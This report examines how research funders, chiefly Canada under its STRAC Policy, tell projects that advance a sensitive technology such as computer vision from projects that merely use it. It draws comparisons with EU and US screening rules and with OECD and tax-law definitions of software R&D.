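# Dual-use grant screening: telling the advancement of a technology from the use of existing capability

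## What dual-use grant screening is and what it asks

Dual-use grant screening is how a research funder checks whether a project it may pay for could also serve a military or help someone do harm. For example, a funder might receive two applications. One team wants to train a new image-recognition method that finds small objects in poor photographs more reliably than any existing method. The other team wants to count nesting seabirds in photographs of sea cliffs, using a recogniser that anyone can download.

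Both teams work with computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts meaning from images. The Government of Canada lists computer vision, with image classification and object detection as examples, among the research areas that foreign states may want to exploit. A funder that went by the field alone would treat the two applications alike. But the first team would produce a method that an army could put in a drone, while the second would count seabirds. This report is about whether a funder can write a rule that separates the two, and whether that rule works in less clear cases.

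### The terms

*Dual-use* means able to serve both civilian and military ends. Grant-making took the term from export control. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Union's law, explains that the term covers software and know-how as well as physical goods. An export officer has an item to examine, whereas a funder must use a proposal to judge knowledge that nobody has produced yet.

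In the life sciences, the term also covers research that others could misuse to cause harm, even with no army involved. The United States had a policy on "dual use research of concern" in this sense until 2026. According to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, that policy has been replaced by a new one that drops the phrase from its title.

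*Grant screening* means the checks a funder makes for security or misuse risk, separate from its judgement of scientific merit. The two can conflict, because a better proposal gives more cause for concern. If a new image-recognition method is bad science and fails, for example, no foreign army gains anything from it.

*Applying* existing capability means using a technology for another purpose without improving it, as the seabird team does. *Advancing* a technology means producing knowledge or tools that help improve the technology itself, as the other team does.

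That verdict depends on the *baseline*, the level of knowledge or performance against which a funder judges an advance. Suppose the downloaded recogniser keeps confusing guillemots with razorbills, and the seabird team retrains it on a few thousand of its own labelled photographs. The result is better than the recogniser the team downloaded, but it is routine work for any competent vision laboratory. If the baseline were the best system in some military's classified inventory, even the first team's new method might not be an advance. When a rule about advancing technology doesn't specify the baseline, applicants have to choose one themselves.

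### Three different worries

Funders do not all screen for the same reason, and a check built around one worry can miss the others.

Canada's main concern is that knowledge will reach a foreign military. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), in its *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (the STRAC Policy), describes the illicit transfer of knowledge in fields such as AI, quantum computing and genetic engineering as a major challenge to the country and its allies. Since 1 May 2024, the federal granting agencies have refused under this policy to fund projects that advance a listed technology if a researcher on the team has ties to a listed military or state-security institution. Refusal requires both the topic and the ties, and the same department strongly encourages work on these technologies with like-minded partners.

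The European Union has traditionally worried that civilian money would pay for weapons work. It has left military research to other channels, such as the European Defence Fund, according to *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, which argues for rethinking that practice. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, has required its projects to have a civilian focus, so research meant for an army fails the requirement whether that army is friendly or hostile. An exception came in June 2026, when the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups and smaller companies, opened its grants and equity investments to dual-use technologies and launched a separate €100 million call for defence companies, as EUbusiness reported in *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026).

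The broadest concern is that anyone might misuse the results. According to *Security Appraisal* (Misiak, 2026), a European Commission briefing for applicants, the Commission's security check is meant to prevent results from being used for crime or terrorism. *Ethics Appraisal Procedure* (Fernandez-Ranada, 2026) adds a kind of misuse that Commission staff handle as an ethics question, outside the security check, such as surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties.

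A project can easily raise only this last worry. If the seabird team used its downloaded recogniser on the faces in a protest march, it would have made a surveillance tool. The work would still not improve any technology or produce a weapon, and a foreign army would learn little from it.

### Where screening happens in the life of a grant

Screening can begin before anyone applies. When it issues a *call*, the announcement in which a funder sets out a topic and invites proposals, the Commission flags some Horizon Europe topics as security-sensitive. Every proposal under a flagged topic goes straight to full scrutiny. According to Misiak, the Commission flags most topics in the programme's civil-security section. This method is crude because it sorts projects that do not exist yet, but the funder doesn't have to rely on applicants to notice a problem.

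At the *application* stage, applicants mostly screen themselves. All Horizon Europe applicants fill in a table of yes-or-no questions about misuse and classified information. The guidance note *Potential misuse of research* (2024) requires those who foresee a risk of misuse to explain it and set out how they will prevent or reduce it, and suggests, for example, redesigning the study around dummy data. In American life science, the lead researcher must attest in writing whether the proposed work could make a biological agent more dangerous. In Canada, the named researchers attest to their affiliations only if they have first decided that the project advances a listed technology.

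*Merit review* comes next, when experts judge the quality of the science and leave aside most security questions. They do check whether the project meets the civilian-focus requirement, as the European Commission's *Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021) explains.

Some proposals then go through a separate *security check*. In the European version, Commission staff and national security experts can clear a proposal, attach conditions to it, or reject it. They reject it when the information is too sensitive, or when the applicants lack the experience or authorisation to handle it. Under the new American policy, a single independent body does the comparable review in biology, and should send the funding agency a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Funders want to keep most projects out of this stage partly because the wait can be that long.

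At the *award* stage, the Commission writes the outcome of its security check into the grant agreement, so a team that agreed to restrict a deliverable or appoint a security officer is contractually bound to do it. Checking can continue after the award. Canada's funders review a random sample of the grants they have already made, which keeps this check from delaying funding decisions.

*Changes during the work* complicate any screening rule. Suppose the seabird team, trying to fix miscounts on crowded ledges, invents a better way to separate overlapping objects. It applied as a user of computer vision but has now advanced it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the Government of Canada tells researchers in this position to inform the funder and to hold off on the work that advances the technology until they have approval. Under a stricter American rule, biologists whose work may have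 become dangerous, as the policy defines it, must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

*Publication* is the last stage. The knowledge already exists by then, so a funder can only influence who sees it and in how much detail. European security conditions can limit a report's circulation. Canada's agencies treat a paper as an activity supported by the grant, so a co-author who worked on the project while tied to a listed institution can put the team in breach. The US government encourages journals to consider stricter review for manuscripts that describe potentially dangerous work on pathogens, but does not require it.

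### Four kinds of test

At any of these stages, the funder needs a question for assessing the project. Funders use four kinds of question, and the results for the two image-recognition projects depend on which kind they use.

| Test | What the funder asks | New recognition method | Seabird count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement test | Does the project advance a listed technology? | Caught | Exempt while the team only uses the recogniser |
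| Purpose test | Is the project meant for civilian or military use? | Clear if the intended use is civilian | Clear |
| Threshold test | Does the work cross a set stage of maturity, performance figure or amount of computation? | Depends on where the line is | Depends on whether the line applies to the tool or to the team's own work |
| Consequence test | What harm could the results foreseeably do, whether or not the methods are new? | Depends on how directly the method would help someone do harm | Clear, until the cameras face a crowd |

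Canada's granting agencies use an advancement test, and Horizon Europe uses a purpose test. The clearest example of a consequence test is the American policy of July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). It lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen spread more easily and making a vaccine against it less effective. The policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. The prohibition applies even if the researchers use only standard laboratory methods.

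Threshold tests often rest on the *technology readiness level*, or TRL, a scale from 1 to 9 for how mature a technology is. Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti (2025), in *Scaling up ideas*, trace it to NASA, which devised a seven-step version in the late 1970s for space technology and extended it to nine steps in the 1990s. In the form that Horizon Europe uses, the levels run as follows:

- TRL 1 to 3: researchers observe basic principles, formulate a concept, and prove it by experiment.
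- TRL 4 to 6: they validate the technology in a laboratory, then validate and demonstrate it in a relevant environment.
- TRL 7 to 9: they demonstrate a prototype in operation, complete and qualify the system, and prove it in actual use.

A funder or a university can then set a threshold on the scale. For example, Aalto University tells its researchers in *Technology Readiness Level (TRL)* that, for export control purposes, results from work at TRL 1 and 2 generally count as basic scientific research. Results at TRL 3 and 4 need a case-by-case decision, and results above TRL 4 do not count as basic scientific research.

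The scale measures closeness to use, not novelty or danger. The seabird team's recogniser may well be at TRL 9, because other people finished it years ago, but the team itself has contributed nothing to computer vision. The scale also fits AI badly. Trucco and colleagues point out that an AI system can consist of several groups of functions, each at its own level of readiness, so a single number for the whole system may not mean much.

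### Why a funder would exempt mere use

A funder that screened everyone who uses a sensitive technology would screen nearly all researchers. Canada's list has eleven broad categories, and its entries include machine learning, data mining, text classification, high-performance computing, genome sequencing and satellite positioning. An ecologist who tags birds with GPS loggers uses one of these, as does a historian who runs old newspapers through text-classification software and nearly any medical researcher with a large dataset. Software is now part of most research, and AI is part of more of it every year.

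The Canadian government does not intend the list to cover the use of technology that is already ubiquitous in research. It describes AI as "cross-cutting" because many other fields depend on it, and gives a social scientist's use of AI to sort through data as an example of an exempt project.

Once a project counts as advancing a listed technology, each researcher with a named role must sign an attestation, and the whole team, including students, must stay free of ties to the listed institutions until the grant ends. If these duties applied to every project that makes interesting use of computers, the few cases that matter would be hard to find among thousands that don't, and the officials and outside experts who check the cases would have less time for each.

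Exempting users also makes sense on the merits, at least against the worry about foreign militaries. If a tool is already available to anyone, a hostile army does not need the seabird team to get it. It might want a university's unpublished work, which is roughly what an advancement test is meant to identify.

The argument is much weaker when the concern is misuse, since a tool that everyone already has can still do damage in a new place. The Canadian government's own *Sensitive Technology List*, which informs export controls, foreign investment reviews and research security, treats the specific application of a technology as an important factor in whether its use could injure national security. An exemption for mere use ignores that factor, and the funder accepts some risk in return for a caseload it can handle.

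## Canada's test: does the research advance a sensitive technology or only use it?

Canada's federal granting agencies refuse a grant under the STRAC Policy only when the research aims to advance a listed technology and a team member has a current tie to a named organisation. The policy covers university research funded by the three agencies, which are responsible for health, natural sciences and engineering, and social sciences and humanities. It also covers grants from the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which funds research infrastructure.

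### Two conditions

According to NSERC's *Implementation of the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern* (2024), slides from the natural sciences and engineering agency, the main applicant first answers yes or no in the online grant system to whether the proposed research will aim to advance a listed area. The attestations and the ban on ties to 103 named organisations apply only if the answer is yes. Otherwise, the applicant has nothing more to do.

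The organisations are universities, institutes and laboratories that the Canadian government considers connected to foreign militaries or state security services. The policy is in principle neutral between countries, but the institutions are in China, Iran and Russia, according to Castanet's *Canada's scientific study of oceans may be vulnerable to foreign adversaries*.

A person has a tie if they work at one of these organisations, hold an appointment there, do research there, or receive money or in-kind support from it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada counts the use of laboratory space, software and databases as in-kind support, so free access to a named university's database could be a tie. Past ties don't count, so a degree from a named university doesn't give someone a tie if they have no obligation to return.

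Suppose a member of the seabird team holds a part-time post at a named university. The team can still get its grant, because counting birds with a downloaded recogniser doesn't advance any technology on the list. The team with the new image-recognition method can get its grant too, as long as none of its members has such a tie. But if that seabird researcher joins the image-recognition team, that team's application becomes ineligible until the researcher gives up the post or leaves the project.

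The agencies apply the test to each grant separately. A researcher can run a project that advances a listed technology and also work with a colleague from a named university on something unrelated, as long as that colleague has no part in the sensitive project.

Universities liked having lists. University Affairs' *Universities welcome clarity on national security rules* reported that Ian Milligan, who oversees research at the University of Waterloo, said they gave researchers and support staff needed predictability. The list of organisations is predictable because a university is either on it or not. The technology list is less predictable because, even when a field is on it, it also matters whether the research advances the technology or only uses it.

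Neither of the STRAC Policy's two steps requires applicants to say whether their research is dual-use. That question falls under the separate National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships, which apply to certain grants with outside partners. In its February slides, NSERC (2024) tells these applicants to consider whether their research may be dual-use, whether it advances a sensitive area, and whether it could strengthen a foreign military to Canada's detriment. Applicants can propose measures to reduce the risk, and the agency can fund the project with those measures in place. The STRAC Policy has no equivalent option. The guidelines are meant to identify and mitigate risks in partnerships, whereas the STRAC Policy is meant to prevent a particular combination of research and affiliation (Government of Canada, 2024). Both have used the same technology list since January 2024.

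### Taking the definition apart

A grant aims to advance a listed area if the funded work is meant to support the discovery or creation of "knowledge that contributes to progress in the development of a technology" in one of the list's sub-categories. Most of the words in this definition affect who has to answer yes.

Applicants answer before they do the research, so the definition has to depend on what they aim to do. A team that tries to build a better image recogniser is aiming to advance computer vision even if it fails, and its members must stay free of disqualifying ties until the grant ends. If a team only planned to count birds but happens to develop a better recogniser, its original answer of "no" was still truthful.

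The official FAQ makes this less clear. In it, the Government of Canada tells researchers to judge their aim by considering the intended use of the research and its "possible outcomes or resulting data". Research can have many possible outcomes that it doesn't aim for. Almost any ambitious use of machine learning could lead to a better method, and the FAQ gives no indication of how likely an outcome must be to count. The phrase "intended use" could also mislead applicants into thinking that a peaceful use exempts them from the policy, but the definition has no such exception. For example, a new method for finding lost hikers in drone footage advances computer vision just as much as one for finding soldiers.

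The research also only has to *contribute* to progress. The definition sets no minimum size for the contribution and doesn't require the knowledge to have obvious military value. A paper that makes one kind of neural network slightly more accurate would count, as would a theorem about why such networks learn. Basic research gets no special treatment, unlike in the export-control advice that Aalto University gives its staff.

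The phrase "generation or discovery" in the policy's definition suggests that the knowledge must be new, but the government hasn't specified to whom. If a university team works out a training technique that an AI company already uses in secret, the technique is still new to the public. That should probably count as a discovery, since a foreign army could learn the technique from the university but not from the company. Tax authorities, which also have to decide what counts as an advance in software, have had to be more precise.

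Users are exempt because the research must advance the technology itself. If the seabird team uses computer vision to find that guillemots now nest a week earlier, it has advanced ornithology rather than computer vision.

Finally, a project counts as sensitive for this purpose only if it falls under one of the listed sub-categories. If it fits one of the eleven broad headings but none of the sub-categories, the government merely encourages the team to be careful about its partners. How much this helps depends on the field. The sub-categories under sensing include side scan sonar and magnetometers, and an engineer can usually tell whether a project is about one of those, but the ones under AI are whole disciplines.

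A list of technologies can also miss sensitive research that isn't about technology. An oceanographer who maps the sea floor with a purchased sonar only uses a listed technology, even if the map could help a foreign navy. The Council of Canadian Academies, a non-profit that convenes expert panels, studied research security for the federal government and found no comprehensive measures for identifying sensitive ocean research, as Castanet reported. The panel concluded that no single measure could identify all sensitive research.

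### The entries for AI and software

Applicants must consult Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's research list, *Sensitive Technology Research Areas*. Most of its AI entries are under AI and big data, and other entries relevant to people who write software are under digital infrastructure and quantum technology.

| Entry | What it covers | Examples on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Programs that improve their decisions by training on data | Deep learning, neural networks, evolutionary computation |
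| Computer vision | Extracting meaning from digital images | Image classification, object detection, depth perception |
| Natural language processing | Making sense of human language | Text classification, tokenization, semantic analysis |
| Data science and big data | Automated analysis of data to inform decisions | Data mining, data warehouses, predictive analytics |
| Digital twins | Virtual models that use sensor data and AI to predict how a physical object will behave | None |
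| AI chipsets | Custom chips for running AI algorithms efficiently | None |
| Advanced computing | Powerful systems for complex calculations | High performance computing, edge computing |
| Cryptography | Keeping data and communications secret | Post-quantum and homomorphic encryption |
| Cyber security | Protecting connected systems and their data | Cyber defence tools, moving target defence |
| Distributed ledgers | Shared records with no central controller | Blockchain, cryptocurrencies |
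| Quantum software | Software and algorithms for quantum computers | None |

The AI entries are very broad. The one for natural language processing mentions predictive text, which has been on ordinary phones for many years. The one for data science covers extracting "deeper insights, predictions or recommendations" from data, which is a fair description of applied statistics. Some entries in other fields set a threshold. Imaging devices must go beyond typical consumer equipment, and nanomaterials must be smaller than 100 nanometres. None of the AI entries has a threshold, so a small neural network that runs on a laptop falls under machine learning just as the largest models do.

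The list doesn't cover software in general. Compilers, operating systems and spreadsheets have no entries of their own, although a project on one could come under high performance computing or cyber security.

The sub-categories therefore filter out very little AI research. A chemist can often answer no because their subject isn't on the list, but someone who works on AI will nearly always find theirs, so their answer depends on whether the project advances the technology.

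Even universities sometimes lose sight of this distinction. The University of British Columbia's *Advancing Sensitive Technology Research Areas* has researchers check first whether a project involves a listed area, and then whether it advances that area. But the summary in the University of Toronto's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (STRAC) Policy* refers to research funding "in any" of the listed areas. The word "advance" appears further down, in the name of the form. A researcher who read only the summary could conclude that the seabird team had to sign.

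### Technology that is already everywhere

The list's introduction exempts technology that "may already be ubiquitous" in research, but only when the research uses the technology without advancing it. Text classification is ubiquitous, so the exemption covers a sociologist who runs ten thousand survey answers through a standard classifier, but not a computer scientist who invents a better one.

The STRAC Policy itself has a wider exemption, which covers research that will "merely use an existing technology", whether or not that technology is common. The two wordings can give different results when a tool exists but is rare. For example, atomic interferometer sensors, which can detect tiny variations in gravity, are on the list. Suppose a hydrologist borrows one of the few that work outside a physics laboratory and uses it to look for groundwater. The sensor is not ubiquitous, but it exists,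 and the hydrologist isn't trying to improve it.

The policy's wording should probably take precedence, because the policy defines which grants are in scope, and the FAQ likewise exempts a project that is "only using or applying" a technology. But the narrower wording makes more sense for security. A foreign army can get common tools anyway, but not a sensor that only a few laboratories have. Someone who operates that sensor for two years may learn much about how it works, and could take that knowledge to a named institution without having aimed to advance the technology.

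### What the official guidance adds

The government's example of a social scientist who uses AI to sort data is an easy case, because the results are about people and the AI is only a tool. Harder examples would have been more useful. The University of Calgary's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations* (2024) includes the question of how to tell whether a project advances a listed area or only uses it, but the answer repeats the official definition and gives no example.

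The FAQ adds that if the social scientist in the example makes advances in AI along the way, they must report them to the funder. This requirement catches projects that a test based on aims would miss because their results differ from the plan.

There are two versions of this duty. The social scientist has to report an advance that has already happened. A team whose research changes course has to tell its own institution as well as the funder, and get approval before it starts on the sensitive part. Requiring approval first works when the team plans the change, but it works badly when the advance is an accident, because the team has already had the idea before it can ask. The natural solution is to report the idea promptly and stop developing it until the funder replies, though the FAQ doesn't cover this.

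It is also unclear how significant an advance must be before a researcher has to report it. Anyone who uses AI seriously will find small tricks, such as a better way to phrase instructions to a language model or a setting that cuts the error rate. Read literally, the duty to report "advances in relation to AI" could include these, and here the FAQ doesn't repeat the limit to sub-categories. If every user reported every trick, the agencies would get thousands of reports they couldn't use. Presumably researchers use common sense and report very little.

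The duty lasts only while the grant is active. The FAQ doesn't specify exactly when that period ends for most university grants, but for Canada Foundation for Innovation grants it ends on the day the team submits its final financial report.

When a grant pays for several projects and only one of them advances a listed technology, the applicant has to answer yes for the whole grant. The ban on ties then extends to everyone whose work the grant supports, including people who don't work on the sensitive project. For example, a five-year grant for coastal ecology might fund four projects that use computer vision and one that improves it. A field assistant who only climbs cliffs and changes camera batteries could be a problem if they count as research staff and have a post at a named university. Since the agencies judge each grant separately, the team could avoid this by applying separately for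 the project that improves computer vision. That seems reasonable, and it would keep the sensitive work away from the person with the tie, which is the purpose of the policy.

For doubtful cases, the government advises researchers to "lean towards a cautionary approach", on the grounds that they know their own work best. This means they should answer yes if they can't decide. Doing so takes most teams little effort, because nobody on them has a tie and the form is one page long. But a team member with a tie would have to give up a post or leave the project over research that may not be sensitive. Researchers in that position can ask the agency that runs the competition, or go through their university to the government's Research Security Centre, which gives advice on individual cases.

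Advanced weapons is the only one of the eleven categories without sub-categories to narrow it, and under the FAQ the policy covers any grant that advances a weapons technology during the research. The wording for this category also omits the reference to aims, possibly on purpose. According to the FAQ, the category has military or national security applications by nature, so there is less reason to give an applicant the benefit of the doubt. The grant still has to *advance* the weapon. A surgeon who studies how to treat blast injuries doesn't improve any weapon, and nothing in the FAQ suggests that such a project would count.

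### The second list, and what happened in 2026

In February 2025 the government published the *Sensitive Technology List*, which has the same eleven headings as the older research list. Only the older list determines whether a grant comes under the STRAC Policy. The newer one is a reference for the whole government. *New sensitive technology list to inform Canada's national security efforts*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, explains that the newer list isn't legislation and doesn't restrict anything by itself.

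Public Safety Canada developed both lists with scientists from across the government. It was already working on the broader list when it drew up the research list, which came out first, in January 2024. When the broader list was launched, the Government of Canada (2025) said it would inform future updates to the research list but not replace it.

Those updates could matter a great deal for AI and software. The newer *Sensitive Technology List* has a separate entry for generative AI. The research list doesn't mention it by name but already covers generative models under machine learning, because they are neural networks. The newer list's machine-learning entry is longer and includes "all neural networks", random forests and statistical inference. Most quantitative scientists use statistical inference, so an applicant working from this entry would need the exemption for mere use even more.

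Offensive cyber tools are a bigger change. In the newer list they are a type of advanced weapon, and the entry covers methods such as exploiting weaknesses in software. In the research list, the cyber security entry is about protection, and the short paragraph on weapons doesn't mention cyber tools. If the government copied the newer entry into the research list, a grant to study how AI could break into computer systems might come under the stricter wording for weapons, even if the researchers only wanted to help defenders.

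The newer list also has a different working definition of sensitive technology, which includes technologies with novel *applications*. That is hard to reconcile with a policy that exempts every application of existing technology. If the review of the research list adopted this definition as well as the longer entries, the policy would have to exempt fewer uses of existing technology.

None of this has happened yet. In June 2026 the FAQ still described the review as upcoming and told researchers to keep using the older list. In July 2026 the research list still had its eleven categories and no entry for generative AI, and the policy's definition was unchanged. In March 2026 the University of Waterloo's *Policy on Sensitive Technology Research & Affiliations of Concern (STRAC)* still put the number of named organisations at 103. The *Sensitive Technology List* shows no sign of revision either.

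In late October 2026 the government released its first national security policy in more than 20 years, the Privy Council Office's *The Plan for a Stronger Canada* (2026). It lists emerging technologies, including computing power for AI, first among eight capabilities that Canada wants to build and protect. NetNewsLedger's *Ottawa puts economic resilience at centre of new national security plan* (2026) reports that the government wants to share more information with research institutions and will propose changes to national security law within a year. The report doesn't mention any change to the STRAC Policy.

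### Datasets, benchmarks and software libraries

Much of what computer scientists produce falls between a new method and a simple use of an old one. The official examples don't cover such work, so an applicant has to go back to the definition.

Sometimes the test gives a clear enough answer. Suppose engineers build a digital twin of a new bridge to predict when its cables will need replacing. Digital twins are on the list, and this one didn't exist before, but it is another example of a known technology, and people who develop digital twins would learn little from it. This suggests a rough, unofficial reading of the definition, in which a project advances a technology if specialists would learn something from the project that helps them improve that technology. By the same reasoning, the seabird team that retrains its recogniser on a few thousand labelled photographs is still a user.

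A dataset is harder to classify. If the seabird team keeps its labelled photographs and uses them to count birds, it is still only using computer vision. If it publishes them, other people can train recognisers on them, and vision researchers may need images of small, overlapping birds in poor light. Although the team's aim was to count birds, the FAQ tells applicants to consider "resulting data", and better training data often improves a recogniser more than a better algorithm would. The fairest answer may depend on why the team is publishing. A team that asks for money to build a large public dataset for training object detectors is plainly aiming to advance computer vision, while ecologists who share photographs so that others can check their counts are not.

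*Benchmarks*, which are standard sets of problems for measuring and comparing systems, contribute to progress because developers rely on them to find out where their systems fail and whether a change has helped. One could argue that a benchmark falls outside the definition because it doesn't itself make any system better, but I expect a specialist reviewer would count a new general benchmark for object detection as an advance. A hospital study of how often one existing program misses tumours is much closer to use, because it helps the hospital decide whether to rely on the program but gives developers relatively little information.

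The definition is hardest to apply to a *software library*, a collection of code that other programmers build on. Suppose a team uses only textbook techniques to rewrite the open-source code that thousands of groups use to train neural networks, and training then takes half as long. The definition is about knowledge, and the team may not have produced any, yet its code would do more for machine learning than most papers on the subject. The work could still count, because the definition also covers research that aims to *support* the generation of knowledge, and a faster library does that for everyone who uses it. But on that reading, the plotting package those users draw their graphs with would count too, and nobody would call that sensitive.

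The closest available guidance concerns equipment. The University of Calgary tells applicants for infrastructure grants that the infrastructure is unlikely to advance a listed area, but that the research it supports might. If at least one project using the infrastructure aims to advance a listed area, the policy applies to the project leaders and team members, though not to everyone else who uses the equipment. This test works for equipment like a microscope, where users book time, but not for code that anyone can download. Some user of every popular library will always be trying to advance machine learning, so all of these libraries would fall under the policy.

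A team with such a library can answer yes and sign the forms if it has no ties to named organisations. If it has a tie, it should ask the Research Security Centre before applying, because the published definition supports either answer.

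## How research statistics and tax law define an advance in software

Government statisticians and tax officials also have to decide whether work like that software library is an advance. Statisticians do this to count a country's research spending, and tax officials do it to decide which companies get tax relief for research. Both have published more detailed rules than Canada's granting agencies have, and companies have argued over the tax rules in court. But these rules are meant to measure or subsidise research, and some would work badly for security screening.

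### The statisticians' five criteria

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out the main statistical rules in its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook for measuring research and development (R&D). It defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. The seabird count is R&D by this definition because it aims at new knowledge about birds. A grant screener asks the narrower question of whether the project includes any R&D *in software*.

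To count as R&D, an activity must meet five criteria:

- Novel: it aims at new findings. In a company, these must be new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: it starts from original ideas that aren't obvious, which excludes routine changes.
- Uncertain: nobody can be sure at the start what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the team plans and budgets for the work and keeps records.
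- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the results, so the knowledge can't stay only in the team's heads.

Of the Frascati Manual's criteria for R&D, novelty and creativity would be useful in grant screening. The requirements that the work be systematic and transferable or reproducible would not, because they exist to make R&D countable. An accidental discovery may fall outside the statistics, but a foreign army could use it as well as a planned one. And funders worry about know-how that stays in a researcher's head when that researcher also works for a military institute.

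For software, the manual adds that the project must depend on a scientific or technological advance, and must aim to resolve an uncertainty systematically. The advance can be small. An upgrade to an existing program may count if it adds to the stock of knowledge, but using software for a new purpose "does not by itself constitute an advance". That is close to the exemption for mere use that Canada's granting agencies adopted nine years later. The manual also gives examples:

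| Counts as R&D | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| New operating systems and programming languages | Business software built with known methods and existing tools |
| More efficient algorithms based on new techniques | New user functions in an existing program |
| Original encryption or security techniques | Standard methods of encryption and security testing |
| Search engines based on original technologies | Websites built with existing tools |

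Customising a product for a particular use doesn't count as R&D either, unless the work adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. By that rule, retraining the seabird team's recogniser isn't software R&D, but developing a new way to separate overlapping birds could be.

The software library from the previous section would probably not count as an advance, because it uses only textbook techniques. Leaving it out matters little for research statistics but might matter more for security screening, because armies also train neural networks.

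The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft of guidance since published in final form, goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. Preparing data is R&D only if it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Designing and training a model is in most cases at best "experimental development" (using existing knowledge to make or improve products), because most teams rely on existing model libraries. Testing a model can count as R&D, depending on what uncertainty the test resolves. Routine monitoring and maintenance almost never count.

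The same guidance retells an Australian government example that resembles the seabird project. An imaginary company wants to use satellite images to improve the irrigation scheduling system it sells to farmers. It trains a model on different combinations of images and weather data to see which predicts soil moisture. The company concludes that these experiments are R&D because no expert could have known the answer beforehand. But it learns mostly about soil and satellites, and it may not have improved machine learning at all.

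The OECD also warns that automation could make much of this work routine, so that statisticians would have to stop counting it. This is awkward for security screeners, because if AI tools let any competent programmer build a good target-recognition system in an afternoon, the work would no longer be an advance, but the system would be as useful to an army as before.

### The British test and the competent professional

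British tax law gives companies relief for R&D. Government guidelines with legal force define the term, and HMRC, the tax authority, reproduces them in its manual as *CIRD81910* (2023). A project qualifies if it seeks to advance overall knowledge or capability in a field of science or technology by resolving scientific or technological uncertainty. An advance in the company's own knowledge isn't enough. The company doesn't have to succeed, just as a Canadian grant applicant only has to aim to advance a listed technology.

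There is uncertainty when a "competent professional working in the field" couldn't readily find out or work out whether something is possible, or how to do it in practice. The guidelines use the same hypothetical professional to decide whether an improvement is genuine and non-trivial. This makes the test much easier to apply than simply asking whether a project advances a technology. An applicant may think everything in the project is new, and an official may know nothing about the field, but both can ask a computer-vision engineer whether the work is routine.

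Several of the British rules bear on the hard cases in grant screening:

- Fine-tuning that doesn't materially affect the underlying technology doesn't resolve any uncertainty. The wording is older than today's language models, but it fits a team that adapts one to its own documents.
- Moving existing technology into a new trade with only minor changes isn't an appreciable improvement.
- Assembling software components in an established pattern involves little or no uncertainty. If a competent professional can't readily deduce how to combine them, though, the combination can be R&D even when every component is standard.
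- A product can be an advance without performing better than existing ones, for example if new technology makes it cheaper.

The rule on combinations matters for AI because many AI systems combine existing models and tools. A team can truthfully write that it isn't improving any of the parts and still be advancing the technology of the system as a whole.

British tax rules accept an advance in any field of science or technology. A company that searches for new drug molecules is therefore doing R&D even if its computer search is entirely routine, because the advance is in knowledge about drugs. This test would mislead a grant screener unless the screener named the field and asked whether the project seeks an advance in machine learning or in computer vision.

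### Canada's tax credit

Canada's government uses a similar definition in its tax system. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Guidelines on the eligibility of work for scientific research and experimental development* (2021) require the "generation or discovery of knowledge" that advances the understanding of science or technology. The STRAC Policy's definition of advancing a sensitive technology starts with nearly the same words, but the tax guidelines explain them at much greater length.

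The agency considers new knowledge necessary when the available knowledge isn't enough for anyone to tell whether the company can reach its objective. The company must then try to close the gap by forming a hypothesis and testing it through experiment or analysis. The work doesn't qualify if the company avoids the problem with a known workaround.

Applying existing technology in a new setting can qualify as an advance if the company finds that existing knowledge isn't enough to make it work there, so a project can both apply a technology and advance it.

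The agency also wants the new knowledge to be conceptual, such as a theory or a prediction model, and doesn't accept data or measurements alone. The seabird team's labelled photographs would therefore not qualify. But this is a poor rule for screening AI research, because good data can improve a system a lot, and the official guidance on the STRAC Policy doesn't follow it.

Canadian courts apply five questions from a 1998 case, *Northwest Hydraulic Consultants*: whether there was a technological uncertainty that standard procedures couldn't remove, whether the company formed hypotheses to reduce it, whether it followed the scientific method, whether an advance resulted, and whether it kept detailed records. *Did the CRA shred its old SR&ED policy on eligibility of work* (2022), by the Canadian law firm Torys, argues that the Canada Revenue Agency's newer guidelines only reword these questions.

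### Software in court

The best-known recent British case concerns Get Onbord Ltd, which wanted to use AI to automate the identity and risk checks that banks make on new customers. RandDTax's *GOL's R&D Tax Credit Claim vs HMRC's Claim Denial* (2024), a tax adviser's summary of the judgment, describes a system that combined open-source code libraries, machine-learning models such as decision trees, an existing translation tool and a large amount of new code. HMRC refused relief, arguing that this was routine work with existing technology, that similar products were already on the market, and that any advance was internal to the company.

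In July 2024 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, ruled for the company. According to ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024), the tribunal held that the guidelines don't require "complete novelty" and that individual components needn't be new. The company had argued that, on HMRC's reasoning, no software project could be R&D, because all software projects use existing algorithms.

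The witnesses' expertise also mattered. The company's former director had no formal qualifications in software, but he had written code and had built models for investment banks for more than 25 years, so the tribunal accepted him as a competent professional. The HMRC officer had no experience of technology and had never handled a software claim. The tribunal found him honest, but his evidence was of no real help. A funder whose staff have no technical training would be in a similar position if an applicant disputed its decision.

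Using existing components doesn't guarantee that a claim will succeed, either. About a week later, the tribunal ruled against another software company, Tills Plus. According to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Firm Denied R&D Credit for Failure to Advance Science or Tech* (2024), the tribunal found that the company had spent its money on combining existing products, with no evidence that this would resolve any technological uncertainty.

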